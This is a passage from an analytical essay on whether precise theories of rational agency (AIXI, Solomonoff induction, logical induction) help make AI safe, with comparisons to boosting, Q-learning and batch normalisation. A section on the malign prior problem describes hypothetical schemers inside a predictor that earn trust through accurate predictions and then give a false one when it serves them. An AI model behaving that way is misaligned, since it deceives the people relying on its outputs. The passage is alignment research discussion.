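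Ngo's remaining objection was to the idea of perfect rationality. He suspected that intelligence was like counting upwards, which never approaches a largest number, rather than like adding sides to a regular polygon, which brings it closer to a circle. One organism can be fitter than another, but the idea of a perfectly fit organism, which might live for ever or have infinitely many young, makes little sense. Similarly, one mind can be more intelligent than another without there being a perfect mind that both resemble to some degree.

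Ngo therefore separated the claim that intelligence follows laws people can understand from the claim that it has a well-defined upper limit. The first could be true even if the second was false, and he now reserved "realism about rationality" for the second. He thought much of MIRI's work on AIXI, logical induction and decision theory studied intelligence at this limit, where even a successful theory might not make much sense. He thought the best way to find a theory was to study how intelligence functions, perhaps by combining cognitive science with machine learning. This gives people who want a theory a reason to start with working algorithms.

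Demski partly agreed, and had been moving away from perfect rationality in his own work. But he thought Ngo had misread logical induction, which describes how the beliefs of reasoners with limited computing power should improve over time. In his view, researchers in agent foundations had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to dismantle it, though he granted that they usually started from an idealised reasoner and tried to make it more realistic.

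Ngo answered that this would achieve little if the starting point was incoherent. If AIXI isn't useful to study, he said, then AIXItl, a version of it with limits on time and program length, probably isn't either. Demski didn't defend AIXItl, but he defended the starting point by pointing out that gamblers calculate expected winnings and statisticians use probability theory, although neither group reasons perfectly.

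These examples show that an idealised theory can be useful to people who fall far short of it, but not that more computing power always brings an agent closer to some ideal. The agent in Demski and Garrabrant's banknote problem does worse with more time, because it then finds the proof that makes it take the $5. Researchers can look for a better definition of the ideal, as Demski does, but they can't assume that there is one.

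### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo later accepted much of what he had criticised. In an early exchange, the commenter Villiam compared the search for a theory of intelligence to early astronomy. In his analogy, some people insist that planets must move in circles, and others say that nature is too complicated for any simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the true orbits. Ngo replied that planets are relatively easy to describe with mathematics. He argued that sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know why start-ups succeed, would do better to experiment than to write elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

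By 2025 he wanted researchers to treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He said this in the discussion of Altair's essay, adding that he would have to reread his own old essay to be sure how close his view now was to realism about rationality.

Ngo had left OpenAI by then and wanted a theory of agency that applied at every scale, from the parts of a person's mind to companies and countries. He thought expected utility theory gave a poor account of how agents can combine into a larger one. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten slices of cake, and each cares only about how many slices they get. If they merge into one agent that maximises 0.6 times Alice's slices plus 0.4 times Bob's, it will give Alice all ten, because that scores 6 and an even split scores only 5. With equal weights, every way of sharing out the ten slices scores 5, so the agent is indifferent between them.

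Ngo's alternative was for Alice and Bob to adopt a procedure such as "one cuts, the other chooses", which works even if they can't trust each other to be honest about what they want. A commenter objected that if they valued every slice equally, each would accept a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much cake. The commenter concluded that a merged agent that gave everything to one of them could still be a good deal for both beforehand. Ngo agreed, but said this would quickly stop working once the bargaining was less than ideal.

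Ngo still thought that agents with unlimited computing power were not very relevant, but he had come to value agent foundations for its study of idealised interactions between many agents. He now saw logical induction as an example of that.

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform* (2026), Ngo wrote that the principles of agency are the same on every scale, so he expected evidence from economics, sociology and politics to help with technical alignment. He also said his research was moving towards more foundational questions than he had expected.

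The same year, Ngo commented on *We are confused about agency*, an essay whose author thinks researchers probably already have most of the concepts they need to describe agency. Ngo compared expected utility theory to physics before Einstein, when anomalies pointed to a much better theory. The author replied that physics was a poor guide. Expected utility theory works quite well for ideal agents, and there may be no single elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, only different theories for different aspects of their behaviour. Another commenter argued that a correct theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed. The author pointed out that this gives a condition such a theory would have to meet but doesn't show that the theory exists.

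Ngo's change of mind is only weak evidence that a theory of rationality can be precise enough to build on. He called his 2025 proposal half-formed, and a finished theory would be much stronger evidence. By August 2025, Altair had spent more than three years trying to explain agency in general without reaching a theory definite enough to test, and thought it might take a few more.

### Shah's argument about levels

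*Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes Ngo's original doubt that there was any neat theory to find from Shah's doubt that a theory would help people align AI. Shah began by observing that people build complicated things in levels, and that people working on one level rely on the level below without thinking about it. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can assume that it will give the sum. In C, whole numbers usually can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so the programmer sometimes has to think about how the machine stores them. If every level had exceptions like this, people would soon have too many to keep track of. Logic gates are so predictable that people could build a search engine from them, even though nobody could explain one in terms of logic gates alone.

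Imprecise theories can still be useful for conclusions that follow closely from them. Evolutionary theory implies that overusing antibiotics will make them less effective, because resistant bacteria will survive and multiply. That conclusion is one step from the theory, and people can explain it in the theory's terms. Filan offered the more ambitious examples of management advice, which seems to make companies more productive even though it rests on rough theories, and the United States government, which its founders designed using an incomplete theory of liberty. Shah accepted these as successes but thought they too were only one step from the theory.

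His argument against MIRI's research then had three premises:

1. It is very hard to use an imprecise theory to build things two or more levels above it.
2. Advanced AI systems are two or more levels above the theories that MIRI works on.
3. Those theories will always be imprecise.

Shah held all of this with weak confidence. The levels he had in mind included levels of abstraction and also what riceissa called "levels of indirection", the steps between the theory and advanced AI. As Shah understood MIRI's plan, AI researchers would use the theory to change how they did machine learning, and machine learning would then produce safe advanced AI. If the plan was instead to build advanced AI without machine learning, Shah wanted to know when the theory would take limits on computation into account.

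This was also why he preferred ideas that directly concern real AI systems, even imprecise ones. He argued by analogy that biologists who want to know how antidepressants work should study what happens when an animal takes one, even though asking what makes animals fit may also be interesting.

Demski replied that precision and practical use are different things. Astronomy is very precise but has few industrial applications, while medicine is messy and has many. People rarely apply evolutionary theory because evolution is slow, but they would need it badly if they were seeding other planets with life over geological time. He argued that a theory of rationality is at least about the right subject for people building intelligent machines.

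### How errors build up, and how designs tolerate them

Suppose a plan needs all three of its levels to hold, and each holds with probability 0.9. If the levels are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

Independence makes little difference at these numbers. The chance of success would be 0.9 if the levels always failed together and 0.7 if no two ever did. The probability for each level matters much more, since at 0.5 per level the chance of success drops to about 0.13. Shah gave no figures, but his conclusion holds only if the probability per level is closer to 0.5 than to 0.9, because a 73% chance of success would be a strong argument for MIRI's research.

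Filan agreed that extra levels add ways to fail, but he pointed out that designers can allow for failures. Some of the transistors in a computer can stop working without stopping the computer. A simple method is to have three parts do the same job and take the majority answer. If each part is right with probability 0.9, all three are right with probability 0.729 and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.243, so the majority is right with probability 0.972. Engineers could do this at each of the three levels, which would raise the chance that the whole plan works from 0.73 to about 0.92.

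That calculation also holds only if the parts fail independently. If all three share a flaw and always fail together, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single part. The vote itself must work, and each part must be right more often than wrong. If each part is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

A mistaken theory of agency would probably cause the kind of shared flaw that voting can't correct. If engineers used the theory to train three networks and it was wrong about what makes a goal stable, all three could fail in the same situation. Filan required the theory to come with error bars, so that designers know how much failure to allow for. Shah would have been surprised if those error bars were narrow enough to be useful. He noted that theories of how well deep networks handle new data generally didn't have useful error bars.

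David Manheim, who later wrote up the arguments about HRAD with Rice, thought precision should mean having error bars. riceissa had defined a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels of abstraction. Manheim objected that every extra level loses some accuracy, however good the theory. Newtonian physics is less exact than quantum theory, but physicists can use it with confidence because they know how much accuracy they lose. For some purposes in economics, he preferred the standard model of perfectly rational people to more realistic psychology, because economists can begin to estimate how wrong the standard model is but can't yet work out how errors in the psychology would affect a whole market.

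Manheim's objection improves the argument, because Rice's definition makes Shah's first premise true by definition, so it supports nothing. With Manheim's definition, the premise becomes a substantial claim that people can't safely build far above a theory unless they can estimate its errors. That is plausible, and it applies to mathematical theories as much as to informal ones.

The other two premises are less secure. One is a forecast that MIRI's theories will always be imprecise, which Shah supported mainly with comparisons to other fields. The other is the number of levels, which depends on how people use the theory. If they applied it directly to a trained network to work out what the network was searching for, they would not have to redesign machine learning first.

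But *Something like realism about rationality* suggests a further premise, that even a precise theory may be hard to apply to AI systems built without it. An internal optimiser produced by ordinary training is such a system, and even with an exact theory of search, people would still have to find the search in its weights. This is the hardest part of Shah's case to answer with better mathematics alone.

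Some supporters of the theory never expected its details to carry over to real AI systems. Yudkowsky wrote that any technique people could use in a real AI would probably have a very simple core, which might take three paragraphs to explain, and that the complicated results around it would not carry over. Bensinger expected mathematical work to also improve informal descriptions of reasoning, partly by showing that people had been using the wrong concepts.

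Shah also conceded that without evolutionary theory, doctors would probably still have noticed antibiotic resistance, but later and after more deaths. An imprecise theory is therefore worth more when people have to get everything right the first time. If AI progress included a sudden jump that people had to prepare for, they could gather less evidence from working systems, and studying those systems would look like a worse strategy. Even then, he said, he would not be convinced that MIRI's strategy was the right one.

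## What have theories of ideal agents produced?

People who disagree about how precise theories of agency could become can also look at what existing theories have produced. AIXI and logical induction are both precise enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about, and researchers have had years to try to derive practical results from each.

### AIXI and the weighting of programs

Marcus Hutter's AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings except that some computer program produces them. At each step t it takes an action a and receives an observation o and a reward r. It chooses its action by this rule:

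aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly what the agent has seen so far, followed by one possible future. A program's length in bits is ℓ(q), and each extra bit halves its weight. The square brackets hold the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead. The alternating sums and maximums work like minimax, except that AIXI averages over what the environment might do instead of assuming the worst. It also assumes that it will choose its own best action at every later step. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest total.

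Suppose AIXI is looking one step ahead, and only two programs, one of 10 bits and one of 13, fit everything it has seen. The shorter program has 8/9 of the weight and the longer one has 1/9. If AIXI goes left, the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 and the longer one predicts 0. If it goes right, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 10. The expected reward is 8/9 for going left and 10/9 for going right, so AIXI goes right, although it will probably get nothing.

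Ray Solomonoff proposed this weighting in 1964 as a general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. Its main attraction is that it limits the number of mistakes. Suppose an N-bit program produces a sequence of bits, and a predictor always guesses that the next bit will be the one with more weight behind it. Each wrong guess eliminates the programs that predicted it, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The weights add up to at most 1 at the start, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2^−N, so the predictor can make at most N mistakes, however long the sequence is.

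The same limit shows why no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. If one could, a second program could run it, find its guess for each next bit, and output the opposite. The predictor would then be wrong about every bit of a sequence that a program produces, which contradicts the limit.

That trick defeats any computable predictor, so each one fails to learn some computable sequence. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports a stronger finding by Sterkenburg, that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. The paper also extends the theory with a predictor that learns which weighting of programs to use instead of starting with a fixed one, but this predictor is also impossible to compute.

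### An AIXI that plays Pacman

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) built the first practical agent directly from the theory, but they had to replace both the search through futures and the sum over programs.

They used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates random futures and runs more simulations for the actions that have gone well so far. Given enough simulations, its estimates converge to the correct values. In tic-tac-toe, checking every combination of nine moves and nine observations would take more than 10⁴⁷ steps, but the agent played almost perfectly with 2,500 simulated futures per move.

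They used prediction suffix trees in place of all programs. A prediction suffix tree gives a probability for the next bit based on the last few bits of the agent's history. In their example, if the latest bit is 0 and the one before it is 1, the next bit has a 30% chance of being 1. As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight. With a maximum depth of three bits, the example tree takes 5 bits to describe and a tree that ignores history takes 1, so the simpler tree starts with 16 times the weight. There are more than 200 billion trees of depth six or less, and the agent used depths of at least 32. Context tree weighting computes the exact weighted average over all the trees, and the computation per bit grows only in proportion to the depth.

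Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games and a version of Pacman. It had to learn the rules of each game from experience. On the small games it approached the best possible play:

| Game | Turns of experience | Search time per turn | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 |
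| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe (random opponent) | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The player gains 10 for opening the door to the gold, loses 100 for opening the other, and loses 1 for each listen, which gives the right answer only 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 on average. After two answers that agree, the player is 97% sure, and opening the door gains 6.7 on average. Listening until one door leads by two answers should earn about 1.08 per turn in the long run. The agent averaged 1.12 over 5,000 turns, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

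In the game extended tiger, the agent must stand up before opening a door, but listening helps only while it is sitting down. When Veness and colleagues replaced the agent's tree search with a simpler method that compares only the options for the next action, the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. On most of the other games, the simpler method did about as well as tree search, so those games mainly tested the agent's learning.

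Pacman was much harder, with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the agent received only 16 bits of information about them per turn. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors. Veness and colleagues expected the agent to do badly wherever a short stretch of recent history is a poor predictor of what comes next, and thought it unrealistic to expect it to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it take random actions while it was learning. AIXI itself explores whenever the information is worth more than the reward it gives up by exploring, but the approximation could not look far enough ahead to judge this.

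People could inspect part of this agent's reasoning. Ordinary code specifies its goal and its search, and an engineer could look up the counts behind any prediction. If *b* ones and *a* zeros have followed a pattern of bits, the estimated chance that the next bit is a one is (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1), which is 87.5% after three ones and no zeros. But the Pacman model consists of such counts for patterns up to 96 bits long or slightly longer, with nothing labelled as a ghost or a wall. Veness and colleagues described what the agent had learned by watching it play. Starting from theory had made the search readable, but it helped much less with understanding the learned model of the world.

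### Training networks towards the ideal

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to get a neural network to learn Solomonoff induction. They noted that there are infinitely many programs, that some never stop, and that outputs can be endless, so they limited the programs' length, running time and output length. They then generated random programs within those limits and trained networks to predict the programs' output.

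A simplified case shows why this might work. Suppose half the training sequences are 0000… and half are 0101…. After a single 0, the best prediction is 50% for each bit. After 01, the next bit is certain to be 0. A network that minimises its loss has to predict as if it were weighing the two programs and dropping the one that no longer fits. The network does this from its input, without any change to its weights, so this is in-context learning.

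Larger networks did better, and large transformers trained on random programs also did well on other tasks. On sequences generated by trees like those in Veness's agent, the largest networks matched context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for such data. The researchers had used the theory to choose the training data, and on this task they could also use it to compare the networks with an optimal score. But the networks may have used a different algorithm to reach that score, and their weights contain no table of counts that an engineer could look up.

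Dewey had worried that approximations might lose the properties that made a theory attractive. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how much a predictor can lose. Let η be the number of bits by which its average loss over a whole sequence exceeds that of the ideal predictor, and let w be the ideal's starting weight for the environment the predictor is actually in. They proved that its total squared error is at most about

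1.1 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If an environment has a weight of 2^−20, or about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total error is at most about 14, but an approximation that is only 0.01 bits worse than the ideal could have a total error in the thousands.

Their proof that such large errors are possible is simple. If a particular opening begins one training sequence in a million, the 10,000 predictions after it can be replaced with coin flips with little effect on the average loss. Each coin flip adds at most one bit, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 10,000 divided by a million, or 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, all 10,000 predictions are useless.

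This gives mathematical support to Filan's argument that a system can do well throughout training and still fail on an input it almost never met there. The theorem shows that a small average loss doesn't rule out such a failure, but not how often training causes one. The extra error is at most a small multiple of η when averaged over environments in the proportions used for training, so a benchmark with the same proportions would barely detect it.

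Li and Teng also found a partial remedy. If no environment is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most a constant times log C + Cη. Developers can keep C small by including more examples of rare but important tasks in the training data. For the full Solomonoff weighting, no computable predictor can keep η finite forever, so the result is useful in practice only for limited sets of environments, like the one Grau-Moya and colleagues used.

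### Logical induction as a market

Solomonoff induction assumes a reasoner that has already worked out what every program does. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) wanted a theory for reasoners that have not done this. Soares had pointed to this gap when he called for research on logical uncertainty.

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day a slow theorem-prover publishes more proofs, and computer programs called traders buy and sell shares at the listed prices.

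Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. Every share bought after that is certain to earn 50 cents, so the trader's profit grows without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits a market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is any market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

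Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one condition, usually because a market without them would give some trader easy money. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. If a statement costs 30 cents and its negation costs 40, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and be sure of $1, without knowing what the statement means. Logical inductors therefore learn to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 100%. They also learn to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no quick way to work it out. When an efficient program can list a series of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give them high probabilities, often long before it sees the proofs.

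A logical inductor can have sensible beliefs about itself. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. At 50 cents or more, it is false and they should sell, so no price seems stable. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by requiring traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Traders who shift gradually from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

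The logical induction algorithm combines the traders into one firm, which gives each trader a limited budget and adds another trader from an endless list every day. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the firm can make almost no money. These prices prevent any efficient trader from exploiting the market, because a trader that could do so would make the firm rich too.

This algorithm is computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but far too slow to use. To enforce the budgets, it has to consider every way in which the statements being traded could be true or false, given the theorems published so far. Each extra undecided statement can double the number of combinations. There is also no general way to compute how long a provable statement's price will take to get close to $1. If there were, a program could determine whether any statement is provable by checking whether its price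 had risen by then, and no program can do that for all statements. The algorithm also can't focus its computation on the question its user cares about. Garrabrant and colleagues called its running time "abysmal" and said that logical inductors were not meant for practical use.

Demski nevertheless thought logical induction had moved the theory towards bounded reasoners, and each day's beliefs do come from a finite calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues likewise called it a first step towards models of agents that reason about themselves with limited powers of deduction. That seems an accurate description of how the theory changed, but logical induction did not give engineers an algorithm they could run. It also does not settle Emmy's choice between the $5 and the $10, because logical inductors are not guaranteed to have sensible beliefs about actions that an agent can prove it won't take.

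### Agents inside the ideal predictor

Supporters of theory-first design hope to avoid optimisers that nobody chose. Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff induction, which looks like the clearest possible account of prediction, might contain many of them.

Solomonoff induction combines the predictions of every program, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Intelligent beings could evolve in one of these universes and work out that someone elsewhere might be using Solomonoff induction to make important decisions. If they could influence their program's output, they could have it predict that person's observations correctly for years, so that the program gained weight in the overall prediction, and then give a false prediction when that served their aims. Researchers call this the malign prior problem because the threat is already present in the prior, the weights that programs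 have before any evidence comes in. Solomonoff induction has no defence against it because, as *MIRI’s Approach* explains, it treats each program as a black box.

The limit on mistakes doesn't help much. Suppose the true explanation of the data takes 110 bits, and a program containing such schemers takes 100. Both have predicted everything correctly so far, so the schemers' program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. When it first predicts something false, Solomonoff induction will assign the falsehood a probability of 99.9%. The program then loses all its weight, and the predictor has made only one of the 110 mistakes it is allowed, but that mistake might be a disastrous decision.

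One objection is that the schemers' program may not be shorter than the true explanation. The program has to specify a universe whose inhabitants must work out which observations to imitate, while the true explanation needs only the laws of the real universe and the observer's place in it. Christiano replies that the schemers could concentrate on the observers whose decisions matter most, whereas the true explanation has to use bits to single out one observer among many. Nobody can calculate either length, so this part of the dispute remains open.

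Another answer is to limit running time. The version of the theory that Grau-Moya and colleagues used stops every program after a fixed number of steps. That would exclude simulated civilisations, because simulating a universe long enough for intelligent life to evolve takes an enormous amount of computation. But it might not exclude a much smaller program that searches for ways to achieve some goal, which is the kind of internal optimiser that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

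One can also accept the argument but doubt that it matters, because nobody runs Solomonoff induction. Dewey thought it unlikely, though possible, that reliable AI would need a "benign universal prior", one without this problem. In the discussion of *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Christiano said that Solomonoff induction and logical inductors have reliability problems analogous to those of machine learning. He thought that MIRI would have to solve them or find a different theory of induction, and that the most promising solutions would also apply to ordinary machine learning.

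If Christiano is right, designers can't get rid of unwanted optimisers just by starting from an ideal agent. The ideal is still useful because it shows that the problem doesn't come only from the untidiness of neural networks.

### Dewey's missing precedent

In 2017 Dewey wrote that he had found no case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system, meaning a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, had helped anyone explain, fix or avoid a problem in such a system. He considered AIXI and Solomonoff induction especially strong evidence, since they were very close to MIRI's work and did not seem to have been applicable to real systems. He allowed that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was useful for inspiration, but he thought this made a much weaker case for HRAD than the one MIRI was making.

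Soares found the observation reasonable. He said AIXI had had little influence partly because it combined ideas researchers were already using, such as complexity penalties and tree search, and combining them added little for people who knew the parts. He preferred comparisons with the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, and expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help as Bayesian justifications help in machine learning. He had also pointed out in *MIRI's Approach* that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was right to start work on general AI.

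This explains AIXI's record but doesn't provide the precedent Dewey asked for. Legg's thesis may have affected when people started, but that is different from helping them make a system safe. Bayes' rule and practical methods that came from learning theory are useful, but none of these is a complete description of how an agent should reason. Veness and colleagues designed a working agent from such a description several years before Dewey wrote. They aimed to show that it could be done, and did not use the theory to fix a fault in other agents.

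By 2026 the strongest form of the claim had become harder to defend. Grau-Moya and colleagues had used Solomonoff induction to design training data for ordinary transformers, and Li and Teng had used it to explain how a model can do well on average and still fail badly in rare environments. Explaining problems was one of the uses Dewey had found no example of. But Li and Teng's explanation concerns an idealised predictor, and neither group used the theory to repair a fault in a deployed system.

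Dewey had said that attempts to apply such descriptions would be very informative, and were the most likely way for him to become more confident in HRAD. Li and Teng's result suggests an attempt that developers could make now, which is to add examples of a rare but important kind of task to a model's training data and measure whether the model's errors on that task fall as the formula predicts.

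## How much has theory shaped practical machine learning?

AIXI has produced few practical results, but that doesn't show that theory in general has done little for people who build learning systems, and Soares preferred other comparisons. Machine learning has many examples in which a theorem led to a method, and many in which a method succeeded years before anyone could explain it.

### From a theorem to a method

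A strong learner is an algorithm that can learn to answer yes-or-no questions with as small an error rate as anyone asks, given enough data. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than a coin flip. In the late 1980s the learning theorists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every problem that has a weak learner also has a strong one. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it does, by showing how to run the weak learner several times on different selections of the data and combine the results. Researchers call this boosting. In the mid-1990s Schapire and Yoav Freund developed a practical version, AdaBoost.

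AdaBoost starts by giving every training example equal weight. In each round, the weak learner looks for a rule that does better than chance on the weighted examples. AdaBoost then raises the weights of the examples the rule got wrong and lowers the others, so that each group holds half of the total weight. For example, if the first rule gets four of ten examples wrong, those four rise from 10% of the total weight each to 12.5%, and the other six fall to about 8.3%. The first rule would now do no better than chance, so the learner has to find a different one. The final prediction is a weighted vote of all the rules, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

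If the rule in round t has a weighted error of εₜ, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong is at most

∏ₜ 2√(εₜ(1 − εₜ))

If every rule is wrong 40% of the time, each round multiplies this bound by 2√(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.98. After 100 rounds the bound is about 13%, and after 339 rounds it is below 0.1%. In a training set of 1,000 examples, an error below 0.1% means no mistakes.

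Boosting became one of the most widely used methods in machine learning. In 2016 Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin, who wrote the boosting program XGBoost, reported that 17 of the 29 winning solutions the competition site Kaggle had published in 2015 used it. Unlike AdaBoost, XGBoost fits each new rule to the errors that remain, but it comes from the same line of research.

The bound covers only the training data. Standard theory in the 1990s suggested that adding rules would eventually make the vote fit noise. But in experiments, the error on new data often kept falling after the training error had reached zero. In 1998, Schapire, Freund and two colleagues attributed this to the size of the majorities, which grow with extra rounds. Leo Breiman then designed a variant whose narrowest majorities were wider than AdaBoost's, but it did worse on new data. So even in the best example of theory coming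 first, researchers were soon trying to explain results the theory had not predicted.

### A proof that stopped applying

Q-learning, Kosoy's example of a method with a proof, comes from Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis. Each entry Q(s, a) in its table estimates the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a number γ below 1. After each action, the method compares its old estimate with the reward r it received plus the best estimate for the new situation s′:

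Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate for the new situation is 10, and γ is 0.9. The experience gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the step size α is 0.5, the estimate moves halfway there, to 6.

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and α shrinks at a suitable rate, such as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The central idea is that errors shrink as they pass back through the table. If every estimate is wrong by at most 10, multiplying by γ = 0.9 makes the next round of targets wrong by at most 9 on average.

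This argument needs a separate entry for every estimate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives a small example of what can go wrong without one. The first of two situations leads to the second, and a single weight w sets both estimates, w for the first and 2w for the second. There are no rewards, so w = 0 would be exactly right. But if the agent updates only from the first situation, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 × (1.8 − 1) = 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

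A deep Q-network uses one set of weights for all its estimates, so the proof that Q-learning converges does not cover it. In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind trained a separate network on each of 49 Atari games, using only the screen and the score. To reduce instability, they trained each network on random samples of its past experience and calculated its targets with an older copy of its weights. Neither precaution restores the proof, but on Breakout the network averaged about 317 points with both and 3 with neither. The networks reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of the games.

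Theory also helped people repair the new method. In 2010 Hado van Hasselt showed that Q-learning tends to overestimate, because it takes the maximum of several uncertain estimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The larger estimate is 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, so on average it is 0.5. Van Hasselt, Arthur Guez and David Silver later showed that the deep Q-network overestimated on Atari games. They had it choose an action with one set of weights and estimate that action's value with another, which reduced the overestimates and raised its scores.

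This comes close to the precedent Dewey was looking for, because researchers used a mathematical analysis of an idealised method to diagnose and fix a fault in a practical one. But the analysis covered only one source of error, and Dewey asked about complete descriptions of reasoning.

### The argument over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received an award for an influential older paper at NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He complained that researchers relied on tricks that worked well but few could explain.

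Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called this insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He thought theorists tend to study simple things until a complicated one becomes important enough to attract them.

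LeCun's more telling example came from his own field. He said that most researchers dropped neural networks for more than ten years, even though the networks worked well, because they had no guarantee that training would converge. They chose methods they could prove things about instead. He compared them to people who look for their car keys under a street light although they know they dropped the keys somewhere else.

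That history is a warning against waiting for a theory before using a method. But one of LeCun's weaker examples is his claim that the computer came before computer science, since Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares alchemy to cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theoretical basis. Cryptographers have a particular need for theory because an attacker will look for the one case in which a cipher fails. Demski and Kosoy make the same comparison because they think a powerful optimiser could find such cases too.

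In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was one of teaching, and that he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that researchers could share what they had learned. He didn't ask for theory to come first. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) added that by rigour they mainly meant better experiments, and that they wanted researchers to behave more like experimental physicists and less like competitors on a benchmark. A colleague had already traced one of the mysteries in their talk to a change in rounding, which had turned one setting from 0.999 into 1 and made the program divide by zero.

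Rahimi and Recht also complained that researchers adjust their networks until the usual training methods can fit them, so a faster optimiser may produce worse results on new data. They called this a leaky abstraction, meaning that people who design networks can't ignore how the optimiser works. It is a good example of the problem that Shah thought would prevent people from building several levels above an imprecise theory. Rahimi's remedy, however, was closer to the analysis of working algorithms than to theory-first design.

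### Batch normalisation and a mistaken explanation

Batch normalisation, a technique that Rahimi and Recht said nobody understood, rescales the signals that enter a layer of a network. Networks train on small groups of examples called batches. For each signal, the method subtracts the signal's average over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. If a signal has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.24, so the rescaled values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network can then stretch and shift these values by amounts it learns.

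Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization. They added it to a leading image classifier and matched the original's accuracy with 7% of the training steps. They argued that training keeps changing the early layers, so the later layers have to keep adapting to new inputs. They called this change in inputs internal covariate shift and thought that batch normalization helped by reducing it.

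In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They trained networks with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalised layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less stable than in a network without batch normalisation. If the original explanation were right, most of the benefit should have disappeared, but the noisy networks trained almost as well as those without noise. Adding the same amount of noise to a network without batch normalisation stopped it from training.

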